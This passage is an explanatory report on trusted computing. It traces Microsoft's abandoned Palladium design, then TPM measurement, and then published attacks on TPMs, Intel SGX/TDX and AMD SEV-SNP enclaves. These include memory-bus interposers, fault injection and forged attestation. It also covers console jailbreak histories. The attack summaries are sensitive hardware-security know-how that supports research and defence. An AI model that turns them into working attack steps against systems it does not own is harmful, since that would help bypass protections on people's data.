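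Juarez denied the report the next day. He said the project was "alive and kicking" (eWeek, *Microsoft*, 2004) and told Naraine it was "absolutely not true that it's being killed" (*Microsoft*, 2004). He said Microsoft was redesigning the system so that existing programs could use it without being rewritten.

The two accounts are more alike than their headlines, since in both Microsoft abandons the version it had shown to developers and hopes to reuse parts of it. At the end of the month, in *NGSCB*, the independent analyst Cherry (2004) advised customers to leave the technology out of their plans until Microsoft published details of the new design.

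Microsoft promised an update by the end of 2004 but did not give one. In April 2005 company officials confirmed to IT World Canada that they had postponed most of the plan. Longhorn would support TPM chips and include a feature called secure startup, which a Windows manager described as "the first manifestation of the grand NGSCB plan". Schoen (2005), reporting from the same conference, wrote that Longhorn would not support remote attestation.

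Secure startup became BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows Vista (formerly Longhorn). The TPM seals the disk's encryption key and releases it only if the PC has started the expected software. A thief who moves the disk to another PC, or starts the laptop with a different operating system, cannot read the files. The owner can still copy the data anywhere. According to Schneier's *Microsoft's BitLocker*, Microsoft at first included BitLocker only in the Ultimate and Enterprise editions and left it off by default.

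### Why Microsoft retreated

The best-documented explanation is that software makers and large customers refused to rewrite their programs. Only programs with a specially written agent could have used the protected area. "We initially required a lot of application rewrite," Juarez told Fisher (2004) in *Microsoft Modifying Palladium*. He mentioned a British bank that was interested but worried about changing its applications, and an American manufacturer that wanted the security to work without any changes.

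Several news organisations reported this explanation, but all got it from Juarez. A company would also rather blame inconvenience than admit that the public distrusted its product. Still, the explanation fits the design. A software maker would have had to pay for an agent before many customers owned the new hardware, while customers had little reason to buy the hardware before programs existed for it. Manferdelli had said at the start that Palladium needed broad adoption to be fully effective. Microsoft did not have this problem with the Xbox, because it chose the hardware and every games publisher had to meet its terms.

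Technical difficulty probably contributed. The design required a new chip and changes to the processor, chipset, graphics hardware, keyboard and mouse, and several industries had to deliver all of this at about the same time. Cherry wrote that the system was "never fully developed", and Juarez admitted that Microsoft had announced something "very, very far off in the future". Longhorn as a whole was also in trouble. Redmond Channel Partner's *How Much Will Longhorn Matter* (2004) described how Microsoft removed its new file system that August and separated other major features from the release. Meanwhile, AMD and Intel had added a simpler protection that stops processors from running data as code, which gave Microsoft some quick security improvements.

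The evidence that public opposition stopped Palladium is only circumstantial. Microsoft kept sealed storage, which the critics had mostly welcomed, and left out attestation, which they had attacked. It could have done this in response to the criticism or because it was short of time, since disk encryption needs no agents, intermediaries or cooperation from other companies. The businesses Juarez described were worried about their own software, not about the censorship Anderson feared. The opposition may have made Microsoft less willing to keep paying for a late project, but the rewriting and the delays would probably have stopped the 2003 design anyway.

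### The predictions in hindsight

Anderson's forecast for 2008 was wrong. People could still bank and shop online from Linux or from a PC without a security chip, even though Vista had been on sale for more than a year by then. He correctly predicted that the chip's functions would move into the main processor, where they would be harder to attack, and that well-funded opponents would still be able to break them.

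EPIC was right about the unique keys but wrong to say that Palladium would filter spam and block viruses. It was repeating claims from the first press reports, which Microsoft had to correct.

Microsoft was right that PCs could have security chips without losing the ability to run other software. The Trusted Computing Group later counted more than a billion devices with its technology, and people run Linux on many of them. But Windows spread the chips without the attestation system the critics had objected to, so these PCs do not prove that the critics' fears were groundless. Attestation later became common on phones, where many banking apps refuse to run if it reveals altered system software. Schoen had expected something similar of banks' websites.

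### A design that nobody attacked

Developers received preview code for Palladium in 2003, but Microsoft never sold a finished system for attackers to study, so nobody broke it. Its history is therefore evidence about whether companies and the public will adopt such a system, not about how well one would resist attack.

Microsoft's FAQ said the company had not designed Palladium to withstand hardware attacks by someone in control of the machine, which was less protection than the publicity suggested. Every console owner in the previous sections had that control, and so did Clara. Schoen's notes mention that an attacker could replace the PC's memory with special memory that an outside circuit could read. Anderson expected attackers to tap the connection between the processor and the security chip, much as Huang had tapped the Xbox.

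Microsoft learned from shared keys like the Xbox's, and each Palladium chip would have had its own keys. According to the FAQ, an attacker who extracted them would compromise only one PC. This is true of sealed data, but England and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with a stolen attestation key could impersonate a genuine machine. If Clara had extracted hers, she could have signed a false statement about any software on any computer, and the drug company's server would have accepted it.

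The remedy was to revoke the key, but someone first had to notice that it had leaked. That would be easy if Clara posted the key online. If she kept it to herself, England and colleagues thought discovery would need a separate check, such as a security officer inspecting the hardware. They expected attackers to compromise some fraction of machines, and advised distributors of copy-protected films to assume that some recipients would bypass the protection and share the films.

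## Security chips and enclaves after Palladium

BitLocker brought one part of Palladium, sealed storage, to ordinary PCs. The other parts came later, in separate products. Intel built isolated memory into its processors in 2015, and cloud companies adopted attestation so that customers could check the servers they rented. Unlike Palladium, these products reached the market, so researchers have been able to buy and attack them.

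### How a TPM records a start-up

A TPM does not stop a PC from running anything. It records what the PC has started, in registers that each hold a single hash. When the PC powers on, the register used for start-up contains only zeros. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only send the TPM a measurement, normally the hash of the next piece of software, and the TPM then computes

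*R*′ = *H*(*R* ‖ *m*),

where *R* is the old value, *m* is the measurement, *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. Each stage measures the next one before running it.

Suppose the PC's firmware measures a loader with hash *L*, and the loader then measures an operating system with hash *O*. The register first becomes *R*₁ = *H*(0 ‖ *L*) and then *R*₂ = *H*(*R*₁ ‖ *O*). BitLocker seals the disk's key to a final value like *R*₂.

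A much simpler rule shows how the register's final value depends on the order and content of the measurements. Each new value is the remainder after multiplying the old value by 10, adding the measurement, and dividing by 97. If *L* is 12 and *O* is 35, the register goes from 0 to 12 and then to 58. If the measurements arrive in the opposite order, it ends at 71. If the order is unchanged but an attacker alters the loader so that its hash is 13, it ends at 68.

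The altered loader is already running when it measures the operating system, so it could send a false measurement. It needs a measurement that changes the register from 13 to 58. Under the simple rule, 25 works because 130 + 25 is 155, which leaves a remainder of 58. With SHA-256, the loader would have to find an *m* for which *H*(*R*₁′ ‖ *m*) equals *R*₂, where *R*₁′ is the register value produced by the loader's own measurement. Nobody knows a practical way to do this. Restarting the PC clears the register, but the firmware then measures the altered loader again.

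No earlier stage measures the first code that runs. An attacker who replaces that code can send *L* and *O* to the TPM while starting different software, so the TPM's record depends on a root of trust, as a console's checks do.

### From an option to a requirement

In 2010 many PCs had a TPM that their owners had never switched on, CBS News reported. Microsoft changed this with Windows 11, released in October 2021, which officially requires TPM 2.0. Many owners did not need a separate chip, because Intel and AMD processors could perform the same functions in firmware, and some only had to change a setting. Millions of older PCs did not qualify for Windows 11.

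On most PCs, the TPM serves the owner's interests. It protects the disk's encryption key from thieves and keeps sign-in keys where a virus cannot copy them. An employer can use it to check that a work laptop started properly, but the employer usually owns it. Some online games are an exception. On Windows 11, *Valorant* will not run unless the player has switched on the TPM and secure boot, which its publisher requires to make cheating harder. Schoen's Owner Override would have let players defeat such checks.

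### Getting at a TPM's secrets

Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small security company, opened a TPM made by Infineon, then the largest manufacturer of these chips. He presented the result at the Black Hat conference in February 2010. His slides, *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010), describe removing the chip from its package, photographing its layers and looking for a protective mesh. According to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010), he could then listen to unencrypted code on the chip's internal data bus. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* reported that the electron microscope cost about $70,000 and the work took six months. Tarnovsky said the technique would work on the whole family of chips with that design, including ones that were not TPMs. A thief would still have needed rare skills and would have risked ruining the one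 chip that held the laptop's key.

Other researchers got the key without opening the chip. In BitLocker's default setting, the TPM releases the disk's key at start-up without any input from the user. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key then crosses the circuit board unencrypted. In 2019 Denis Andzakovic of Pulse Security read it from the wires, as Huang had read the Xbox's key, using a programmable chip that cost about 40 New Zealand dollars. In 2024 Thomas Roth took 43 seconds to read the key from a Lenovo laptop with a device that cost under $10. An owner can prevent this by setting a PIN, which must be entered before the TPM releases the key. The TPM standard also lets software encrypt its messages to the chip, but BitLocker did not do this.

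A firmware TPM has no such wires, since it runs inside the processor. AMD's runs on a small security processor and stores its data, encrypted, in the flash chip that holds the PC's start-up firmware. In *faulTPM* (2023), researchers used voltage faults to extract a secret unique to each processor. They used it to calculate the keys to the stored data and recovered everything in the TPM. The equipment cost about $200, and an attacker would need the laptop for two or three hours.

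This was a worse failure than a key read from the wires. A TPM limits how often anyone can guess a PIN, but an attacker with a copy of its contents can make unlimited guesses on another computer. The attacker also has to induce the fault only once, and after that can just read the flash chip again. AMD had some warning, because *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) had already presented fault attacks on AMD's protection for virtual machines on its servers.

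### Pluton

In November 2020, Microsoft announced Pluton, its own solution to the exposed wires between the TPM and the main processor. Microsoft designed this security processor for AMD, Intel and Qualcomm to build into their main processors, where it can act as the PC's TPM. Microsoft writes the firmware and can update it through Windows Update, so owners do not have to wait for each PC maker to distribute a fix. The first PCs with Pluton appeared in 2022, and Lenovo shipped its early Pluton models with the feature switched off.

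Microsoft traced Pluton's design to the Xbox One, whose security processor also sat inside the main chip. This placement protects against people who tap the board. It does not by itself protect against faults, since *faulTPM* and Gaasedelen both glitched security processors that had no exposed wires carrying keys. Microsoft has said that Pluton keeps some keys in hardware that even its firmware cannot read. This should limit what an attacker gains by taking over the firmware, but neither attack tested it because neither targeted a PC with Pluton.

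### Isolated memory without a second operating system

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let programmers put the sensitive part of a program in an enclave, a protected area like the one Microsoft had promised for Palladium's agents. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to main memory and stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading it inside the chip.

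Programmers had to divide their software into protected and unprotected parts, which was a smaller version of the rewriting that Palladium's customers had refused to do. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP later protected whole virtual machines, so customers could move existing systems into them with few changes.

A cloud company divides each server among several customers' virtual machines and manages them with a hypervisor. A console's hypervisor enforces the maker's rules, but a cloud customer treats the hypervisor as a possible enemy because the cloud company or an intruder may control it. XCA's *Mior* (2026), which presents an attack on SEV-SNP, explains how this AMD technology protects virtual machines from the hypervisor. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory and checks a table that lists the owner of every page, so the hypervisor can neither read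 nor replace the data. A security processor sets up this table when the server starts.

Suppose a hospital wants to run a program on patients' records but has to rent the server. It sends the cloud company a virtual machine that contains the program but no records. As the server loads the virtual machine, the processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents. The processor then signs a report containing the hash and the version of its firmware, which the hospital checks much as the drug company checked Clara's PC. If the report is genuine and the hash matches the virtual machine the hospital sent, the hospital encrypts the records so that only that virtual machine can decrypt them, and sends them.

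The cloud company is now in Clara's position, because it has the hardware in its own building and must not see the data. AI companies use this arrangement for users' conversations. *TDXRay* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor could spy on TDX machines using software alone. The firms warned included Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all publicly rely on such protection to run AI models privately.

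### Encryption that always gives the same answer

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt main memory because somebody may inspect it. For years this threat did the makers little harm, because inspecting memory was expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn which addresses an enclave used, though not read the data directly. Later researchers cited a price of about $170,000 for that kind of equipment.

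The early version of SGX, for personal computers, changed the encryption every time the processor wrote to memory. It also detected an attacker who put old data back. These protections worked for up to 512 MB. Intel wanted its servers to protect up to 1 TB, and gave them up to get there. In the server versions, if *K* is the key, *a* the address and *x* the data, memory contains

*C* = *E*(*K*; *a*, *x*).

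Because nothing in this formula changes with time, the processor produces the same encrypted value whenever it writes the same data to the same address.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer watching the bus sees only two scrambled values but can tell when the answer repeats. If the observer knows the answer once, they know it every other time. Programs that use private keys also handle a limited set of values in an order that depends on the key, and the repetitions can reveal the key.

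The formula also provides no freshness, which means the processor cannot distinguish current data from old data. If an attacker restores yesterday's value of *C* at the same address, it decrypts to yesterday's *x*. The Xbox 360 detected such changes in 2005 by keeping hashes inside the processor, but only for about a megabyte of memory. A server with 1 TB has more than eight billion blocks of the size that console used, too many to store a hash of each on the chip. Designs that store the hashes in main memory and keep only a summary on the chip need extra memory reads, which slow the server down.

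### The studies of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

A team from KU Leuven and other universities built Battering RAM, a device that makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory. It followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack on AMD's protection that needed about $10 of equipment. The chipmakers had fixed BadRAM by checking for such double addresses when the server started, but Battering RAM behaved normally during the check and created them only afterwards. KU Leuven put the device's cost at under 50 euros. SecurityWeek reported that it worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP.

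WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, describes a passive eavesdropping attack using equipment that cost about $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers extracted an SGX attestation key from a server that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted.

Both attacks used servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap team then built a device for the newer DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the device cost under $1,000 to build, using second-hand equipment and ordinary soldering tools. The attack also required control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator already has. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quoted a news report that called it a three-minute attack.

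Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a small Intel-written enclave that certifies the server's other attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues recovered this enclave's private key after watching it sign once. They could then sign a statement about any software on any computer and have it accepted as coming from a genuine, up-to-date Intel server. England and colleagues had described this danger for Palladium in 2003.

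| Attack | Cost of equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and private keys from an SGX enclave and an SEV-SNP virtual machine |
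| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Forged TDX attestation, without taking a key |

AMD's newest processors had a feature that hid encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone reading the memory bus. Researchers with that access took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

The researchers also tested real services. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that its users need not trust the people running the servers. With the stolen key, an operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Another blockchain project, Secret, had given every server in its network the same master key, so taking a key from one server's enclave was enough to obtain the master key and expose the whole network. The original Xbox had the same weakness because every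 console shared a key.

The consequences for Nvidia were less direct. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to its GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and each GPU can sign its own attestation. That attestation doesn't prove that a customer's work is running on the GPU, so the customer also relies on an attestation from the protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. Once the researchers could forge the virtual machine's attestation, they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting any key from the GPU. They passed the checks of two services, one of them for chatting with a language model, while running the work without protection.

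DDRop followed in September 2026. Its board runs at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The board blocks selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it to change the hash TDX had recorded for their own virtual machine. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report identifying the altered machine as a trusted one. A stronger optional TDX mode would have protected other customers' machines from tampering but would not have prevented this forgery. The researchers calculated the board's $159 cost for a batch of ten, excluding labour and development.

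### What the chipmakers replied

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel stated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD also called such attacks out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Intel had told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption on existing processors.

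The companies had excluded physical attacks in their technical documents years before. The exclusion is reasonable for a hospital that rents from a large cloud company with guarded buildings and worries mainly about hackers or other tenants. But many customers had bought the technology so that they would not have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks went furthest, letting anybody join with a server at home as long as it passed attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that even with a guarded data centre, a technician could fit a device, somebody could plant one during delivery, or a government could compel access.

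The first practical response was to check where a server is. Chuang and colleagues reported that several blockchain projects were adding checks that a server is in a known cloud company's data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence of this kind for protected virtual machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) suggests that both the chipmaker and the organisation running a server endorse it. These measures probably work against an amateur with a server at home, but they make the customer trust the operator again, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

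Location is hard to prove through attestation alone. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could let a customer check a genuine server and then divert the customer's data to a different, compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

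By late 2026 neither company had announced server memory encryption that would close the gap. On 9 October Intel said it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. This simplifies Intel's products but does not close the gap, because TEE.fail and DDRop both broke TDX.

AMD did announce chips designed to resist physical attack, though not for the servers that run SEV-SNP. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a press release from November 2026, describes processors for embedded equipment such as defence and industrial systems. A second piece of silicon covers the back of the chip and prevents the chip from starting if the cover is removed. Extra detectors monitor for glitches, including ones that hit two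 power supplies at once. AMD expects to begin production in the first half of 2028. Its customers have so far had to build their own protective enclosures.

### Attacks that needed no hardware

Some attacks on this protection use only software, so the dispute over physical access does not apply to them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted the secret seed behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key so that a customer can reject reports from a version with known flaws. An attacker who has the seed can calculate the key for any version, including a corrected one that the server is not running. The Xbox One's changing keys also depended on a root secret.

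Mior, published that September, made AMD's security processor write the table of page owners to a device the attacker controlled instead of to main memory. The set-up appeared to succeed, but the real table was never ready, so a malicious hypervisor could read protected machines or forge their attestation reports. Both attacks fall within AMD's stated threat model for SEV-SNP. In 2026, a dishonest operator could therefore sometimes defeat these protections without opening the server.

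### Who the attacker is

A TPM in a stolen laptop must resist a thief for as long as the data is valuable, and the owner can help by setting a PIN. A cloud enclave must resist the operator's software, but its maker can tell customers to choose an operator who will keep strangers away from the memory slots. In both cases, whoever looks after the machine is normally expected to want the protection to work.

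Sony and Microsoft had to include physical attacks in their consoles' threat model, because they were selling the hardware to the people they expected to attack it. The same would apply to a chip that limits what an AI company or a government may do with it, because the chip's owner would control the building, employ the technicians and decide who may open the server.

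## How long protection lasted, what a break cost and who attempted it

Tony Chen of Microsoft said in 2019 that the PlayStation 4 had escaped the fate of earlier consoles, but a member of fail0verflow had described running Linux on one in 2016. How long a console's protection lasted therefore depends on what counts as a break.

### What counts as broken

marcan42 (2016), in *Console Hacking 2016*, set out the PlayStation 4 attack in a few steps: take over the web browser, use it to take over the operating system's kernel, and start Linux in the old system's place. The slides dismiss the console's security processor as something "you can just ignore". Specter and ChendoChap explained to Help Net Security why this worked. Sony had left most of the PlayStation 4's protection to the kernel, and other software could reach the security processor only through the kernel. An attacker who controlled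 the kernel could alter that connection too.

As of 2026, Prado knew of no failure of the PlayStation 4's root of trust, so Chen was right if only such a failure counts as breaking a console, but wrong if it is enough that owners can run what they like. Part of the PlayStation 5's root of trust seems to have failed without giving owners that freedom. Sony cannot change the apparently leaked boot ROM keys on consoles already sold, according to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability*, but the keys alone are not enough for a jailbreak.

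Lesser breaks come much sooner. David Buchanan ran code on the Switch 2 one day after its launch, but only with an ordinary program's privileges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*. Buchanan said the exploit had no practical purpose and admitted he couldn't prove that the console wasn't just playing a YouTube video. The original Switch had a similar exploit after 11 days, according to Fragster's *Nintendo Switch 2 Vulnerability Uncovered One Day After Launch*. By the strictest standard, which excludes such exploits, the Switch 2 has lasted 18 months so far.

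In the table below, a console counts as broken once someone has publicly bypassed the limits on ordinary programs. The brackets show how far they got. A cheap, repeatable break is one that an owner or a paid repairer could reproduce without a laboratory.

| Console | Released | First public break | First cheap, repeatable break | Type of failure | Attackers | Equipment cost | Repairable on consoles already sold? |
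|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | 2002 (start-up key) | 2002 (modchips) | Shared key on an open bus, useless integrity test | A graduate student, Linux volunteers | Under $200 | No |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Feb 2007 (hypervisor) | Sept 2007 (timing attack), 2011 (glitch) | Software flaws, then induced faults | Hobbyists | A small, cheap circuit | Software flaws yes, glitch no |
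| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010 (hypervisor) | Aug 2010 (USB dongle) | Induced fault, software flaws, repeated number in signatures | A hobbyist, a small company, fail0verflow | About $150 for the dongle | Partly, until 2012 |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | By 2016 (kernel) | Later browser exploits | Software flaws | Hobbyists | None for the browser exploits | Yes |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | 2024 (apps only), March 2026 (boot ROM) | March 2026, with soldering | Software flaw, then two induced faults | Security researchers | Cheap parts | Software flaw yes, boot ROM no |
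| Switch | March 2017 | By April 2018 (boot ROM) | April 2018 | Programming error in the boot ROM | At least two hobbyist groups | A cable and a piece of wire | No |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | By 2024 (hypervisor, early firmware) | By 2024 on early firmware, Sept 2026 on almost all | Software flaws | Hobbyists and researchers | Little or none | Yes |
| Xbox Series X and S | Nov 2020 | 2024 (apps only) | None beyond apps | Software flaw | Two researchers | None | Yes |
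| Switch 2 | June 2025 | Oct 2026 (system services) | Oct 2026 | Software flaws | One researcher with an AI coding agent | The price of a game | Yes, after 19 days |

### Parts and labour

The equipment was cheap throughout. Felix Domke, one of the hackers who broke the Xbox 360, said in a comment on *Playstation 3 Hacking* that Huang's equipment cost less than about $200. Huang had got some of the parts as free samples. Another commenter priced the PlayStation 3 dongle at $150.

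Labour varied much more. Huang needed three weeks of spare time and Hotz five weeks, while Gaasedelen spent two years on the Xbox One. At an assumed $200,000 a year, two full years of a researcher's time would cost $400,000, far more than anybody spent on parts. The table leaves out labour because nobody billed for it.

AI agents may now be reducing that labour. Hajhamid wrote that, after the two weeks spent on the Switch 2 jailbreak, Codex altered *Mario Kart World*, a game made for the new console, in a day. This was an attack on software, whereas finding a glitch also takes thousands or millions of physical restarts, which an agent can supervise but cannot skip.

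### Linux as the motive

The first attempt at a table of how long protection lasted dates from December 2007, when Domke spoke at the Chaos Communication Congress about why secure chips were still so hard to make. Michael Steil, who had worked on Linux for the first Xbox, argued in a short part of the talk that "Linux Is Inevitable". His table listed 12 devices, including consoles, phones and a pay-TV decoder, with how long each took to hack, the hackers' motive and the side effects.

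Steil saw a fairly clear pattern in which better security took longer to break. Sony's handheld PSP lasted two months and the Xbox 360 lasted twelve. Nintendo's GameCube was an exception, lasting twelve months despite weak security. Steil thought hackers had neglected it while they worked on the more powerful Xbox. The PlayStation 3 was still unbroken when he wrote, and he put this down to OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. He argued that every hack with a known motive had been done to run Linux or homemade software, and that piracy followed as a side effect.

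The table's "not yet" entry for the PlayStation 3 was weak evidence in 2007, when the console was only 13 months old. The console's record was more informative by September 2010, when Steil updated the table. He wrote that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first such system never to be hacked.

That December, Bushing and colleagues put the table in their own slides and restarted the PlayStation 3's clock. They replaced "4 years" with 12 months and the words "hacked after it was closed". The choice of starting point matters a great deal:

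| Event | Months after launch | Months after the slim model dropped OtherOS |
|---|---|---|
| Hotz reaches the hypervisor, January 2010 | 38 | 4 |
| First dongle announced, August 2010 | 45 | 11 |
| Root key published, January 2011 | 50 | 16 |

The time from launch is how long Sony's protection actually lasted. The time from the loss of OtherOS is meant to show how long the console lasted once capable people had a reason to attack it, but it probably exaggerates how fast they worked, because some had started earlier. One exploit in fail0verflow's timeline used OtherOS to reach the graphics chip. Hotz also launched his attack from Linux on an older console, so although OtherOS gave people a reason not to attack, it also helped those who did. A fair figure for the difficulty lies somewhere between the two columns.

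Readers of Steil's article mostly disputed his claim about motives. One said he had written such a hack for piracy, and had added measures against copied games only to protect himself. Others pointed out that the table left out the first break of the Xbox 360, in 2006, which altered the disc drive so that it accepted copies. Domke replied that this was a separate hack, irrelevant to running homemade software, but conceded that it might deserve its own row. A reader also noted that the table left out Sega's Dreamcast, which could run copied games without modification. Adding both would make piracy look much more like a primary motive.

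Steil's figure of twelve months for the Xbox 360 has a similar problem. It fits the date when the anonymous finder first ran unsigned code in private, but the public advisory came three months later.

The Xbox One offers a better test of Steil's thesis because it can be compared with the PlayStation 4, which went on sale the same month and also had an AMD processor. Microsoft eventually let hobbyists run their own programs, but Sony did not. As the thesis predicts, the PlayStation 4 was running Linux within about three years, while the Xbox One's games and start-up chain remained unbroken for more than twelve. However, the Xbox One also had a hypervisor, and marcan42 listed the lack of one among the ways the PlayStation 4 differed from earlier consoles. Either the hypervisor or Microsoft's policy on hobbyist programs could explain the result.

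According to *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Microsoft later restricted what people could run in developer mode, apparently after Nintendo complained about emulators. This change might have helped distinguish between the two explanations. The post argues that it revived the motive to attack, but that most of the people who might have acted on it had moved on. The abstract of Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk suggests another motive, the challenge of the console's reputation as "unhackable".

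On the PlayStation 5, the motives are hard to separate because the same exploit can serve both people who run homemade software and people who pirate games. Matteo (2026), in *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif*, reported a new hypervisor exploit that October and expected it to help people run Linux and homemade programs. A week later, Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, wrote that hackers were breaking new firmware nearly as fast as Sony could release it, and linked this to fears that *Grand Theft Auto VI* would be pirated.

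Steil's strongest claim, that an open console would never be broken, did not hold for the Xbox One. A weaker version is plausible. A maker that gives hobbyists a legitimate way to run their own code loses some of its most skilled attackers, which probably delays a break. Two consoles are too few to estimate how long the delay is.

### Few cases and unfinished lifetimes

Nine consoles from three makers are a small sample, and they are not independent. AMD made the processors in four of them, and Nvidia supplied the processors in both Switches and the chip that held the first Xbox's boot ROM. Attackers also carry knowledge from one machine to the next. Hajhamid chose SmileBASIC partly because hackers had used an earlier version against the 3DS. Doolan noted that Nintendo had withdrawn that version too.

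The dates are those of public breaks. Hackers keep some results private, so a first break may have happened earlier than the recorded date, but not later. While looking for a way into the Switch 2, Hajhamid examined older games with a built-in browser and wrote that he could not yet disclose what he had found. fail0verflow had been wary of releasing exploits because pirates might use them. Console makers also pay people to report flaws privately, and Prado mentions a chain of five PlayStation 5 bugs reported to Sony this way.

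Five of the nine start-up chains are known to have been broken. They lasted roughly 0.3 years (Xbox), 5.8 (Xbox 360), 4.2 (PlayStation 3, to the root key), 1.1 (Switch) and 12.3 (Xbox One), about 24 years in total and just under five on average. That average understates how long protection lasts because it leaves out the four chains with no known break. Those have so far lasted about 27 years in total, nearly half of that on the PlayStation 4.

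Suppose that every console had the same chance of falling in any year. The standard estimate of the average lifetime is then

(total years survived by all consoles) / (number of breaks) = (24 + 27)/5 ≈ 10 years.

Counting the survivors doubles the estimate. Even if this assumption held, the true average could be anywhere from about four to 30 years, because there were only five breaks. The assumption is also false, because the Xbox One's boot code was far harder to attack than the first Xbox's, and interest in a console rises and falls. The figure is useful only for showing that an average of the failures alone is too low.

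Claims that a design is unbroken also go out of date. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (*SoK*, 2025) reviewed more than 50 attacks on circuit boards and concluded that good design could have prevented most of them. They wrote that the latest consoles with strong, properly implemented security had no known modchip vulnerabilities. They cited Chen's account of the Xbox One to illustrate how designers decide which attacks to resist. Gaasedelen broke that console the following year.

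### What the attackers' budgets show

A published attack sets an upper limit on the money needed to carry it out. Huang read a key with under $200 of equipment, so nobody needs to spend more than that on equipment to read it, although they may need his skill. The public record provides no comparable lower limit. A console's survival against hobbyists is little evidence of how it would fare against an organisation with a hundred engineers and its own chip laboratory, because no such organisation has publicly tried.

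Domke doubted that money had ever played much part in console hacking. He asked his critics to name a console hack with a big budget behind it, and argued that spending a fixed sum does not guarantee a result. Few people will invest without knowing whether there is anything to find, which explains why companies usually got involved after hobbyists had shown that a method worked. A government seeking a particular secret might accept a risk that a modchip seller would not.

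Pay television was different, as Domke had allowed it might be. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how pirates forged the smartcards that decrypt satellite channels. By the late 1990s, some pirates were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct the chips. These laboratories usually worked for chipmakers looking for patent infringements by their competitors. Many pay-TV cards shared one secret key, so one successful reconstruction could supply a whole market with forged cards.

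Hardly anybody has attacked consoles by altering or probing the silicon itself. Harrison and colleagues distinguish these attacks from attacks on the circuit board, which include glitches. The features on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on the silicon, so the tools for attacking a board are much cheaper. For this reason, Microsoft left attacks on the silicon out of its plans for defending the Xbox One. Every console break in the table came through software or from outside the chip. These breaks therefore don't show how well the protections would hold against an opponent who could afford to attack the silicon, which Harrison and colleagues consider realistic when the opponent is a state.

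A focused ion beam workstation can cut and rebuild wires inside a chip at a scale of tens of nanometres. Anderson reports that many university laboratories have one and that renting one costs about $100 an hour. He says skilled people are now the scarce resource.

### Modules that erase their own keys

Banks have faced better-funded attackers for longer than console makers have, and their equipment is stronger evidence that hardware can resist an attacker with physical access. Banks use hardware security modules, which are small computers in metal cases, to handle customers' PINs and the keys that protect them. A module keeps its keys in memory that needs constant power. In early versions, opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys, and bank staff then reloaded them from copies in a safe.

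Anderson describes how makers then responded to each new attack. Attackers could cut through the case without lifting the lid, so makers added light and tilt sensors. A maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next, so makers set the core of the module in solid epoxy. A patient attacker could scrape away the epoxy with a knife and probe the chips, so makers of the best modules added a membrane with fine conducting tracks. Cutting into the membrane breaks the tracks and triggers the erasure.

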